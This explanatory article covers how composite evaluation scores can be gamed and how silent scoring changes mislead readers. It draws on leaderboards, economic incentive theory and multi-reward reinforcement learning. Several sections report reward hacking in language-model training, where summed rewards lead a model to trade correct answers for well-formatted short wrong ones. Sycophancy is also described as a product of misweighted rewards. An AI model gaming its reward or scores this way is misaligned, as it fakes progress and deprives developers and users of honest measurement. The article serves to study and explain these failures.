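# Gaming of composite evaluation scores and the detection of silent scoring changes

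## What composite scores and silent scoring changes are

A composite score is one number that combines several measurements of the same system, usually as a weighted sum. Composites were used before they were applied to artificial intelligence. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by Nardo, Saisana and colleagues, gives guidelines for composites that rank countries in areas such as industrial competitiveness and innovation. Public leaderboards now use composites to rank language models, and developers compute them in-house to compare successive versions of a model.

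A composite score can mislead in two ways. Someone who wants to raise it can work on the measurement that is easiest to improve, while the thing the score is supposed to measure gets worse. Or someone can change how the score is computed without telling anyone, and readers then mistake the scoring change for a change in the system.

Composites persist because a decision often needs one ranking. Nine conflicting test results do not settle which model a buyer should choose. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 critical studies of benchmarks, the shared sets of test data and metrics that researchers use to compare models. They quote an earlier survey in which Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam grant that ranking by a single number is "easy and actionable", but think it matters more to know when and why a model fails.

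A single test would also give a ranking, but it covers too little, and, as VentureBeat noted, it no longer helps a company choose between the leading models once they all score nearly perfectly. Still, builders of composites tend to present them with caveats. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), a report on a content safety model, presents its composites as concise summaries to be read alongside the individual results, because the tasks differ in difficulty and form.

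### From test items to a published number

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman et al., 2025) describes any evaluation as three operations: selecting the test items, scoring the output on each, and aggregating the scores. Ordinary accuracy, the simplest case, uses every item, scores each answer 1 or 0, and takes the mean. A composite score aggregates again, combining the results of several measurements into one number.

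In an invented example used from here on, a company wants an assistant that helps its customers. Helping customers is the intended objective, meaning what the score should measure. The company would also like short answers in a fixed layout, but wrong answers don't help customers, however neat they look. The company writes 100 questions, the test items, and an answer key. Two systems, A and B, answer all the questions, and the company stores their outputs.

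A scorer then turns each output into a number. A scorer can be a few lines of code or a language model, which is called a judge in this role. In the example, one script checks the layout, another counts words, and a judge compares each answer with the key and returns 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Averaging each scorer's numbers over the 100 questions gives the three measurements that enter the composite, called components: correctness, format and brevity.

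Real composites mix both kinds of scorer. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks language models, combined nine tests in version 5.0.1 (November 2026). One of them, AutomationBench-AA, gives models tasks in simulated business software, and code checks the final state of the software. Another, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 open-ended questions, and a judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, assesses whether each answer means the same as the official one.

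Components are measured in different units, so normalisation puts them on a common scale. Correctness and format are already shares between 0 and 1, but brevity is a word count, which the company converts with the formula 1 − words/400. A's answers average 200 words, which gives 0.50, and B's average 20 words, which gives 0.95. Artificial Analysis does something similar with AA-Briefcase, a test of office work whose result is an Elo rating, calculated from head-to-head wins and losses as in chess. The firm subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1, so a rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25 and 1,700 becomes 0.60.

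The 400 words and the 2,000 rating points are choices, and other builders let models supply the end points instead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places each raw result between the scores of a weaker and a stronger reference model:

normalised score = (raw score − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference)

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) normalises scores using the lowest and highest scores among all the models it tested, so a model's normalised score depends partly on which other models were tested.

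The company then gives each component a weight, which is the number its score is multiplied by in the composite. It chooses 0.5 for correctness, 0.3 for format and 0.2 for brevity. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15% in the Intelligence Index, so the rating of 1,700 contributes 9 points out of 100.

The aggregation rule is the formula that turns the component scores into the composite. It is usually a weighted sum, sometimes in two layers. *LoCoBench* (2025), a benchmark for programming tasks with very long inputs, sorts 17 metrics into four groups, averages the metrics within each group, takes a weighted sum of the group averages, and rescales the total to run from 0 to 5. Other rules combine ranks instead of scores. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with a style of counselling, ranks the models on each of five metrics and averages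 the ranks. Ranks discard margins, so if two systems are compared on three components, the one that comes first on two of them wins overall, even if it gets nearly everything wrong on the third.

The scoring specification consists of the test items, the answer key, the scorers, the normalisation, the weights and the aggregation rule. Together, these determine the published score for a given set of outputs. The specification also includes small details such as time limits. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis raised the time limit for grading programs in SciCode, one of its tests, from 60 to 300 seconds, and correct programs that had failed for being slow then passed.

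### Two systems and two sets of weights

The company's judge finds 80 of A's answers right and 55 of B's. B does far better on layout and length.

| | System A | System B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Format | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Brevity | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Composite, first weights | 0.68 | 0.75 | | |
| Composite, second weights | 0.73 | 0.67 | | |

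With the first weights, A scores 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.68, and B scores 0.75. B ranks first, although it answers 25 fewer questions out of 100 correctly. If the company changes the weights to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, A scores 0.73 and B scores 0.67, so A ranks first even though neither system has changed.

A leads by 0.25 on correctness and trails by 0.35 on format and 0.45 on brevity, so A wins only if 0.25 times the correctness weight exceeds 0.35 times the format weight plus 0.45 times the brevity weight. If the format and brevity weights keep their ratio of three to two, A wins only when the correctness weight is above roughly 0.61. A company that picked 0.5 because it is a round number would therefore see A lose and buy the worse assistant.

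Whether B's win is a fault depends on the intended objective. Layout might deserve this much credit in a system that fills in forms, but it does not here. Gaming a score means raising it in a way that does not serve the intended objective, or that harms it, so a developer who polished B's layout and length in order to win has gamed the score.

### Who can move the number

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It goes back to a 1975 remark on monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its usual wording in 1997, in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on audit in British universities. When the target is a composite score, it helps to distinguish between a developer, a training algorithm and the score's owner, because each changes the score by different means.

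The developer of A could overtake B without getting any more answers right. If it cuts A's answers from 200 words to 40 and they stay as correct as before, A's brevity score rises to 0.90 and its composite to 0.76. Whether a developer does this depends on how much effort each component takes to improve. Eriksson and colleagues report that recipes for high benchmark scores circulate widely online. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%. One reason it gave was that laboratories would find the index harder to game.

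A training algorithm can game a composite score without any intention to do so. If developers use the composite as the training reward, the algorithm adjusts the model towards whatever raises the score, whether or not that serves the intended objective. The same thing happens with single scores. Eriksson and colleagues retell the case of an image classifier that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. It had actually learned to recognise chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition, which were visible in most of the positive training images. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20%.

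The owner of the score moves the number by changing the scoring specification, often for good reasons. Tests become too easy, answer keys contain errors, and old reference points stop being informative. The owner also chooses when to make changes. Artificial Analysis wrote that it had held back updates to keep its index stable through several major model launches. One organisation can both develop a model and own the score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* replaced its upper reference with stronger models as development went on. With a lower reference of 40, a raw score of 60 is normalised to 0.50 when the upper reference is 80 and to 0.40 when it is 90. The report explains this, but someone who saw only a chart of normalised scores could think that the model had got worse.

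### Announced and silent changes

One model's record shows how far a composite score can move when its owner changes the tests or their judges. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 61 points on its release on 24 July. On 6 August Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judges of three tests and moved a fourth test to a newer version, and the model then stood at 63. In September, after two rounds of new, harder tests, Artificial Analysis listed it at 51. By late November, after a further overhaul, the firm's model page, *Claude Opus 5*, showed 44. Someone who saw only the first and last scores would conclude that the model had lost more than a quarter of its ability.

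These changes also affected models by different amounts, so a reader cannot update an old score by subtracting a constant. In August, most models moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. Between July and September, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 59 to 47. Claude Opus 5 fell ten points over the same period, so its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew from two points to four.

Artificial Analysis announced these changes and keeps a version history, so a careful reader can identify them. A silent scoring change is a change to the scoring specification that alters scores and that the owner does not announce to their users. It need not involve bad intent. Artificial Analysis had to replace judges in the first half of 2026 because the old models were due for retirement. An owner who makes the same replacement but forgets to announce it has made a silent change, as has an engineer who fixes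 a bug in a scorer without changing the version number.

Outsiders often have trouble detecting a silent scoring change. Slight differences in prompts or formatting can shift results considerably, as Eriksson and colleagues point out, so outsiders would need the evaluation code to know why a score changed, and few benchmark owners supply enough of it. *BetterBench*, by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, graded 24 AI benchmarks against 46 criteria of good practice and found that only four came with scripts to replicate their results.

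Even a well-documented composite can be hard to check. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of language models, copies the Intelligence Index total from Artificial Analysis instead of averaging the four category scores. The firm freezes the AA-Briefcase rating used in the total, but the rating on its page may later change, so the total may no longer match the category scores. This discrepancy is harmless, but to someone who doesn't know the cause, it would look just like a silent scoring change.

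The word "weights" can mean either the multipliers in a scoring formula or the parameters of a model, which are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Artificial Analysis uses it both ways, listing the weight of each test in its methodology and noting on its Claude Opus 5 page that the model weights are not public. A notice that "the weights have changed" could therefore mean that the score's owner has changed the formula or that the developer has changed the model. Anyone who has the relevant file can check for either change with a hash, a short string computed from a file that almost certainly changes if any byte of the file does. Artificial Analysis can publish its three multipliers in a file a few lines long, but the developer of a proprietary model keeps the parameter file private, so outsiders cannot hash it.

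## Why a weighted sum rewards work on its easiest component

A developer trying to raise a composite score has limited working hours to divide among its components. With a weighted sum, the best division depends on how much each component improves per hour of work as well as on its weight, so the component with the largest weight may get no work.

### Where the next hour of work goes

Give component i the weight wᵢ, and let its score qᵢ rise with the effort eᵢ that the developer spends on it. With a total effort of E, the developer's problem is to

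maximise w₁q₁(e₁) + w₂q₂(e₂) + … + wₙqₙ(eₙ), subject to e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ ≤ E

One more hour on a component raises the composite by the component's weight times its marginal gain, the amount that hour adds to the component's own score. If this product is larger for format than for correctness, the developer can raise the composite by moving an hour from correctness to format. Further moves raise it until the two products are equal or correctness has no hours left. When the hours are divided to maximize the composite, all components that receive effort therefore have the same product, and a component whose first hour would add less than that to the composite receives none. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this model to AI systems, where the scarce resource is computation.

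Suppose an hour of work on system A, the company's more accurate assistant, adds either 0.01 to correctness or 0.04 to format. With the first weights, 0.5 for correctness and 0.3 for format, that hour adds 0.005 to the composite if spent on correctness and 0.012 if spent on format. Because format improves four times as fast, work on correctness raises the composite more only if correctness has more than four times the weight of format.

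Format will probably get harder to improve as the obvious faults disappear. Suppose each hour of format work adds nine-tenths of what the previous hour added, while work on correctness still raises it by 0.01 an hour. To raise the score fastest, the developer should spend nine hours on format before working on correctness. A developer with no more than nine hours would therefore never work on the wrong answers.

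The second weights, 0.7 and 0.2, rank A ahead of B, as the company would want. But 0.7 is only three and a half times 0.2, so the first two hours still go to format. Weights that rank the existing systems correctly can therefore still reward work on the wrong component.

Brevity may take even less work to improve. If an hour's work on A's instructions can cut its answers to 40 words, that hour adds 0.08 to the composite, sixteen times as much as an hour spent on correctness.

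### What a high composite can hide

In a weighted sum, a gain on one component can offset a loss on another. With the first weights, a gain of 0.10 on format offsets a loss of 0.06 on correctness. The company would therefore see the same score if six more answers in every hundred were wrong and ten more had the right layout.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, calls this effect compensatory masking. He studies software that reads invoices and bank statements, which may copy thousands of characters correctly but misread 1,250.00 as 12,500.00. He proves that for any weighted average of two or more components, each with a positive weight and a score between 0 and 1, one system can have a higher average than another yet be worse on the component that matters most.

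The proof compares two systems. Suppose the critical component has weight w. The first system scores 0 on it and 1 on everything else, so its average is 1 − w. The second system scores b on every component, so its average is b. The first system therefore has the higher average for any b between 0 and 1 − w. In the company's case, w is 0.5, so a system with perfect format, the shortest possible answers and no correct answers scores 0.50. It beats a system that scores 0.45 on each of correctness, format and brevity.

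No real developer would submit the first system, and the proof doesn't show how often masking happens. A larger weight also limits masking. If correctness had a weight of 0.95, the useless system would score only 0.05. When the critical component has weight w, the other components can contribute at most 1 − w, so a system with the composite S must score at least 1 − (1 − S)/w on the critical component. B's composite of 0.75 guarantees only that at least half of its answers are right. To guarantee 95% correct answers, the company would have to demand a composite of 0.975, which would rule out a system that gets everything right but writes at normal length. If a component has a weight of 5%, a composite of 0.95 guarantees nothing about it.

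Lonkar concludes that a weighted average cannot by itself certify that a system meets a critical requirement. He would use it to rank systems only after each has stayed within separate limits on its critical errors. His paper is theoretical and includes no measurements, but his conclusion follows from the arithmetic of averages.

### Paying for what is easy to measure

Economists worked out the effect on effort long before language models had leaderboards. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study an employer (the principal) who pays a worker (the agent) for a job with several tasks. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

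The model assumes that the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, and that each additional unit of effort is more burdensome than the last. The employer sees only signals of this effort, which contain random error and may miss some tasks altogether. Pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to the signals. The worker dislikes risk and the employer is indifferent to it, so the employer must pay the worker extra to accept the uncertain income from a bonus based on a noisy signal.

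Suppose the employer can measure basic skills perfectly and thinking skills not at all. If the teacher puts some effort into both, the best bonus for basic skills is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of teaching thinking skills rises. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the effort that thinking skills lose for each extra unit that the bonus draws to basic skills. If an extra hour is worth 1 on basic skills and 2 on thinking skills, and each extra hour of drill takes 0.4 hours from thinking skills, the best bonus is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If each extra hour of drill takes more than half an hour from thinking skills, the bonus should be negative, even though basic skills are valuable and the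 test measures them perfectly. Where the two tasks support each other, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is larger.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which a fixed wage is better than any bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. The owner of a house hires a builder to renovate it and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not how much care the builder takes. A job done without care is worth nothing. The builder will work up to a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how they are divided between punctuality and care. Any bonus for punctuality therefore moves all the effort to punctuality and makes the job worthless, while a penalty on punctuality moves all the effort away from it.

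Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from the electronics industry that fits the theory. Firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff, instead of independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. But two versions of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model produce this pattern, so it doesn't show which mechanism was at work.

The model applies only partly to AI evaluation. Some developers resemble the builder, since they have customers and reputations and would improve correctness without a leaderboard. A training algorithm has no such motives and changes nothing without a reward, so a fixed wage has no equivalent in training. Effort still shifts towards measured tasks when those motives are absent, and the shift is stronger. Holmstrom and Milgrom end by warning that performance measures may "aggregate highly disparate aspects of performance into a single number" and leave out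 other essential aspects.

### Leaving things out of the score

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied how much harm such omissions can cause. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot optimises a proxy, a stand-in objective that includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its owner values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and adds the four together. The squares of the four amounts can't sum to more than 100. The owner's best outcome is 5 of each, a total of 20. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement, and no amount can go below zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others. The proxy total rises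 from 10 to 14.1, while the owner's total falls from 20 to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles at some state, all attributes missing from the proxy end up at their lowest possible values. Under further conditions, the person's total benefit eventually falls below any given level. This stronger result requires that a missing attribute can fall far enough to cause this loss, and that any sufficiently large change is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute are one way to meet the second condition. Components scored from 0 to 1 can't fall without limit, so the unbounded loss doesn't carry over to most composites. The company could still lose whatever it forgot to score. For example, if long answers contain safety warnings and no component checks for them, the instruction to answer in 40 words will remove the warnings.

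Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied a formal definition of when a proxy could lead optimisation astray. It concerns policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and reward functions, which assign numbers to what a policy does. Write J₁ and J₂ for the total reward that a policy can expect under two reward functions. The pair of functions is hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

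J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, the two functions rank the two policies in opposite orders. Under the first weights, the company's composite and its correctness score meet this definition for systems A and B, since B has the higher composite and A the higher correctness. Under the second weights, they no longer do. But if the company adds a system that scores 0.75 on correctness and 0.95 on both format and brevity, that system's composite is 0.81 against A's 0.73, and the composite and the correctness score are again a hackable pair.

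Skalse and colleagues illustrate how much hackability depends on the set of allowed policies with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it gives a higher reward to cleaning the attic alone than to cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always or never cleans a given room, but hackable if the robot may also choose at random. For example, a robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, has an expected proxy reward of 0.5, while one that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0, even though the first is worth 0.5 to the owner on average and the second is worth 1.

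The general theorem states that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. For any finite set of policies, other unhackable pairs always exist. Developers can vary the layout, length and accuracy of a model's outputs in very small steps, so in practice a composite score is closer to the case of all policies than to the finite case.

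Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is strict, arguably too strict. It counts policies that optimisation is unlikely to find, because they serve the owner well but score badly on the proxy. A hackable reward also won't necessarily be hacked. They cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built imperfect rewards for nine settings and saw hacking in five.

Later work has compared fewer policies or looked for smaller errors that do as much damage. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only the policy that results from its repaired reward with a reference policy, and proves that the repaired reward is not hackable for that pair. This guarantee is much weaker than one for all policies, but it may be enough for someone choosing between the two.

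*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines proxies that reward a means to the goal as well as the goal itself. In its example, a system receives a large reward M for reaching the goal, then must spend a long time in an ordinary state with no comparable reward. The proxy is correct except that it also gives a reward of M/20 for each step spent at an intermediate stage. If the wait after the goal lasts 100 steps, pursuing the goal yields roughly M/100 a step on average, so the system scores higher on the proxy by staying at the intermediate stage forever. Format and brevity are such means for the company, which rewards them whether or not they help a customer.

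Wang and Huang try to predict in advance which aspects of quality an AI system will favour. For each measured aspect, they divide its weight in the reward by its true weight, meaning its worth to the owner. Their distortion index is

D = λ × (reward weight/true weight) + (1 − λ)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the evaluation drives the system's behaviour. An unmeasured aspect gets only 1 − λ. They claim that if all aspects respond equally to effort, a measured aspect with an index above 1 gets too much effort.

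That claim is too strong, because total effort is fixed and more effort on one aspect leaves less for the others. Take three aspects of equal worth whose scores grow with the square root of effort, and let λ be 0.5. Suppose the reward gives the first aspect a weight of 1.2 and the second a weight of 9, and the third is unmeasured. The first aspect then has an index of 1.1 but receives less than 5% of the effort, when the ideal share is one-third. The index is more useful for comparing aspects, and even then the owner must check how easily each improves.

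Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as AI systems gain tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and each pair can fail in its own way. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of quality that the evaluation covers tends towards zero. This assumes that a constant fraction of the pairs needs separate checks. A test of the finished work might catch many faulty interactions at once, so the assumption may be too pessimistic for some tasks.

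### Three explanations for one higher score

It is not always a fault when a composite rises while one of its components falls. Suppose a new version of system A drops from 0.80 to 0.74 on correctness and improves from 0.60 to 0.80 on format. Under the first weights, its composite rises from 0.68 to 0.71.

This may be a legitimate trade-off. If the company, seeing the component scores, would have accepted six fewer correct answers for twenty better layouts, the higher composite reflects what it wants. Someone who cares only about correctness may object, but their disagreement is about the intended objective.

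The cause may instead be a flaw in one component. Perhaps the layout script checks only for the opening of a table, and the new version produces broken tables that pass. In that case, format has not improved, and the company should repair the script. Lowering the weight of format would reduce the reward for good tables as well as broken ones.

The loss may also come from how the scores are combined, even when every scorer works. The scorers correctly register better tables and more wrong answers, but the company would never have agreed to that exchange. The company has to change the weights or the aggregation rule, because a more accurate layout script would not fix the problem.

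The company can tell these cases apart by having people judge a sample of old and new answers. If their judgments differ from a scorer's results, that component is flawed. If they match the results of every scorer, only the owner can decide whether the trade-off was worthwhile, and the owner should do so before learning which version won.

Causes can also overlap. Wang and Huang attribute sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear, to giving user satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy. But they also say that human raters struggle to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing wrong one. This means accuracy is also measured poorly, which changing the weights alone wouldn't fix.

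### When a weighted sum is right

If the components measure what they should and each weight matches the component's value to the owner, the composite is the intended objective. The owner then wants the substitution that looks suspicious in the examples. An hour should go to format if it produces more value there than on correctness, and a developer who makes the easiest improvement first is being efficient. Wang and Huang define the ideal allocation of effort as the one that maximises a weighted sum with the true weights.

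Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, make a stronger argument using a model that separates actions from the scores they produce. A student can raise the test mark by cheating, the homework mark by copying answers from the internet, or both marks by studying. The teacher wants the student to study but sees only the marks. A grading rule is reasonable if higher marks never lower the grade and there is always some mark whose increase would raise it. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any reasonable rule achieves the desired split of effort, some weighted sum does too.

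Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to both the test and homework marks, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark. With equal weights, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. If the test counts for more than two-thirds of the grade, cheating raises the grade more than study does. But if cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour, half an hour of each adds 2.5 points to both marks. That is more than an hour of study adds, so no weights can make study the better choice. The teacher then needs better measurements, such as a supervised test.

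The theorem therefore supports weighted sums only when whoever chooses the weights knows how each action affects each score. It also concerns directing effort and doesn't imply that a high average guarantees anything about a single component, so it is compatible with Lonkar's result.

The defence depends on the components being valid and the weights matching their true value. Components do fail, but an owner can test a scorer against human readers and repair it. The weights are harder to get right. No composite includes everything its owner values, and leaving something out gives it a weight of zero. Owners also choose weights for reasons unrelated to value, such as a preference for round numbers or, at Artificial Analysis, the wish to make gaming harder.

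Even a careful owner may find that no fixed weights are correct. Suppose a wrong answer is worth nothing to the company whatever its layout, a right answer is worth 1, and a right answer in the proper layout is worth 1.25. If layout is equally good on right and wrong answers, the average worth of an answer is

correctness × (1 + 0.25 × format)

For system A, this makes a small gain in correctness worth 5.75 times as much as an equal gain in format. For B, which has fewer correct answers for good layout to improve, the ratio is 9. Under the company's first weights, the ratio was 1.67. By the company's valuation, an hour of work on A's correctness is worth 0.0115 and an hour on its format is worth 0.008. The developer should therefore work on correctness first, but the weighted sum gives more credit for an hour spent on format.

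An owner can still use weights that are right for the present state and revise them as the system changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that small improvements in the proxy also benefit the person if the proxy contains the attributes that currently yield the most value for the resources they use, and the robot doesn't waste resources. The owner must then update the proxy before the system has moved too far. If the composite is published, the owner also has to announce each update as a scoring change.

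## What happens when language models are trained on combined rewards

An owner can revise weights by hand when the system changes once a month, but reinforcement learning changes a language model hundreds of times in one run. The model produces outputs, scorers rate them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rated outputs more likely. The rating is called the reward. The algorithm can optimize only one number, so a developer who uses several scorers must combine their ratings into a composite score, which serves as the reward. The main reward is the component that matters most to the developer, usually correctness. The other components, such as format or brevity, are secondary rewards.

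### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the expected reward, then compares each answer's reward with that prediction. GRPO doesn't need this network because it compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt.

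The model first writes a group of answers to one prompt, often eight. The scorers rate each answer, and the aggregation rule turns the ratings into a single reward r. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The updated model then generates new groups of answers, and the cycle repeats.

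Suppose the company trains its assistant on the sum of correctness and brevity, each scored 0 or 1. In a group of four answers, one is right but long, two are wrong but short, and one is wrong and long. Their rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the first three each get an advantage of 0.58 and the last gets −1.73. The algorithm uses only the sums, so it reinforces each of the two short wrong answers as strongly as the right one.

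### A rising reward and a falling accuracy

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) recorded how quickly training on combined rewards can go wrong. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, on 10,000 mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward was 1 for a correct final answer. The format reward was 1 if the response consisted of a marked block of reasoning followed by a marked answer. The length reward was 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens (the word fragments that language models write) and fell to 0 at 3,000 tokens, where generation stopped.

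Between steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The rest of the sum, which came from the format and length rewards, rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2. This gain of 0.70 outweighed the 0.17 loss in accuracy. Responses became much shorter over the same period, and most were soon wrong answers that earned both the format and length rewards.

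A solution of 2,700 tokens earned the same length reward as a guess of 50, so the length reward alone does not explain such short answers. But a long solution may reach the limit before it closes its answer block and then lose the format and length rewards as well, a risk that a guess avoids. Yuan and colleagues add that the shift sustains itself, because once guesses dominate, few groups contain a correct answer for the algorithm to reinforce.

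After training, the models were tested on three sets of problems: MATH-500 and two sets from the American competitions AMC and AIME. The experiment compared fixed equal weights with three methods that adjust the weights during training. Of two earlier methods, one favours the lowest-scoring rewards and the other favours those improving fastest. The third method is the paper's own. The scores are averages over the three tests, out of 100.

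| Training of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Format | Length | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| More weight on low rewards | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 |
| More weight on improving rewards | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| Yuan and colleagues' method | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Training with fixed weights reduced the model's accuracy by a third but raised its composite score by 29 points. Its composite is also higher than that of the model trained with the new method, which solves 23 more problems in every hundred. The untrained model has the lowest composite, although only one of the trained models is more accurate. Accuracy makes up 33% of the composite, and its weight would have to exceed about 51%, with the rest split evenly, for the model trained with the new method to rank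 above the one trained with fixed weights.

All these figures come from single runs. The AIME set has only 30 problems, each repeated 32 times, and the repeats add little evidence because the models always chose the most probable next token. Gaps of a few points between methods could therefore be chance, but fixed weights cut accuracy on the 500 problems of MATH-500 by 14.4 points, from 86.4 to 72.0.

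### Weights that follow the training

Yuan and colleagues' method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, moves weight to rewards that lag behind. For each reward i it keeps a running average μᵢ, in which the newest batch of answers counts for one-tenth, along with a running standard deviation σᵢ and the latest change in the average, Δᵢ. With the settings used for mathematics, it computes three factors after every step:

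shortfall = softplus(5 × (mean of all averages − μᵢ))

volatility = 1 + σᵢ / (μᵢ + 0.001)

stagnation = softplus(−5 × Δᵢ)

The function softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) is close to 0 for very negative z and close to z for large positive z, so a factor shrinks smoothly without ever reaching zero. The method multiplies the three factors for each reward, then rescales the products to get weights that average 1 for the next batch.

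Suppose the running averages are 0.09 for accuracy and 0.94 each for format and length, with no recent change, and every reward is either 0 or 1. The shortfall factor is 2.89 for accuracy and 0.22 for the others. The volatility factor is 4.1 for accuracy and 1.25 for the others, and the stagnation factor is the same for all three. After rescaling, accuracy has a weight of 2.87 and the others have 0.065 each. A wrong answer that earns both secondary rewards is worth 0.13, and a right answer that earns neither is worth 2.87. With equal weights of 1, the wrong answer would be worth 2 and the right answer 1.

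The method raises the weight of any reward that the model rarely earns, whatever the reason. If a faulty scorer returned 1 at random for one answer in fifty, the method would give that scorer's reward a large weight too, and training would amplify its noise. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not check whether the rewards are valid.

The published accuracy is also the highest obtained. Varying the settings one at a time gave accuracies from 54.45 to 60.72. Every setting beat fixed equal weights, but two ended slightly below the untrained model's 55.92. Removing any one of the three factors lowered accuracy to between 56 and 57.

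Fixing accuracy's weight at half of the total produced an accuracy of 45.92, which was better than with equal weights but still ten points worse than without training. When the adaptive method started from the same weights, accuracy reached 57.39.

Adaptive weights make the training record harder to interpret. The reward at step 200 comes from a different formula than the reward at step 100, so a rise between them could reflect better answers or new weights. Developers cannot tell which from the total alone, so they need to log the weights and component scores at every step.

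### A model with one shortcut

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this kind of failure follows from the aggregation rule itself. It analyses a simple model with one prompt and two rewards, a main one and a secondary one, each 0 or 1. The language model can do nothing, take a shortcut or make a real attempt. Doing nothing earns neither reward. A shortcut always earns the secondary reward, and also earns the main one with probability η. A real attempt earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns the main reward alone with probability ρ, or nothing.

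The compatibility of the rewards, η, is how often one response can earn both. The success rate, ρ, is how often the real attempt succeeds when it does not earn both.

If the compatibility is 0.1 and the success rate is 0.9, the shortcut earns 1 from the secondary reward and an average of 0.1 from the main one, for a sum of 1.10. The real attempt earns the main reward with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 and the secondary one with probability 0.1, for an average sum of 1.01. If the owner values the main reward at 0.9 and the secondary one at 0.1, the shortcut is worth 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 and the real attempt is worth 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.83. The shortcut therefore has the higher summed reward but is worth less than a quarter as much to the owner.

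Li and colleagues prove a theorem about symmetric aggregation rules, which give the same result when the two rewards swap places. The combined score must be higher when a response earns one reward than when it earns none, and must never fall when a response earns more. Under these conditions, if η and ρ are both below 1, the probability that a model trained with GRPO takes the shortcut tends to 1, whatever the model did at the start.

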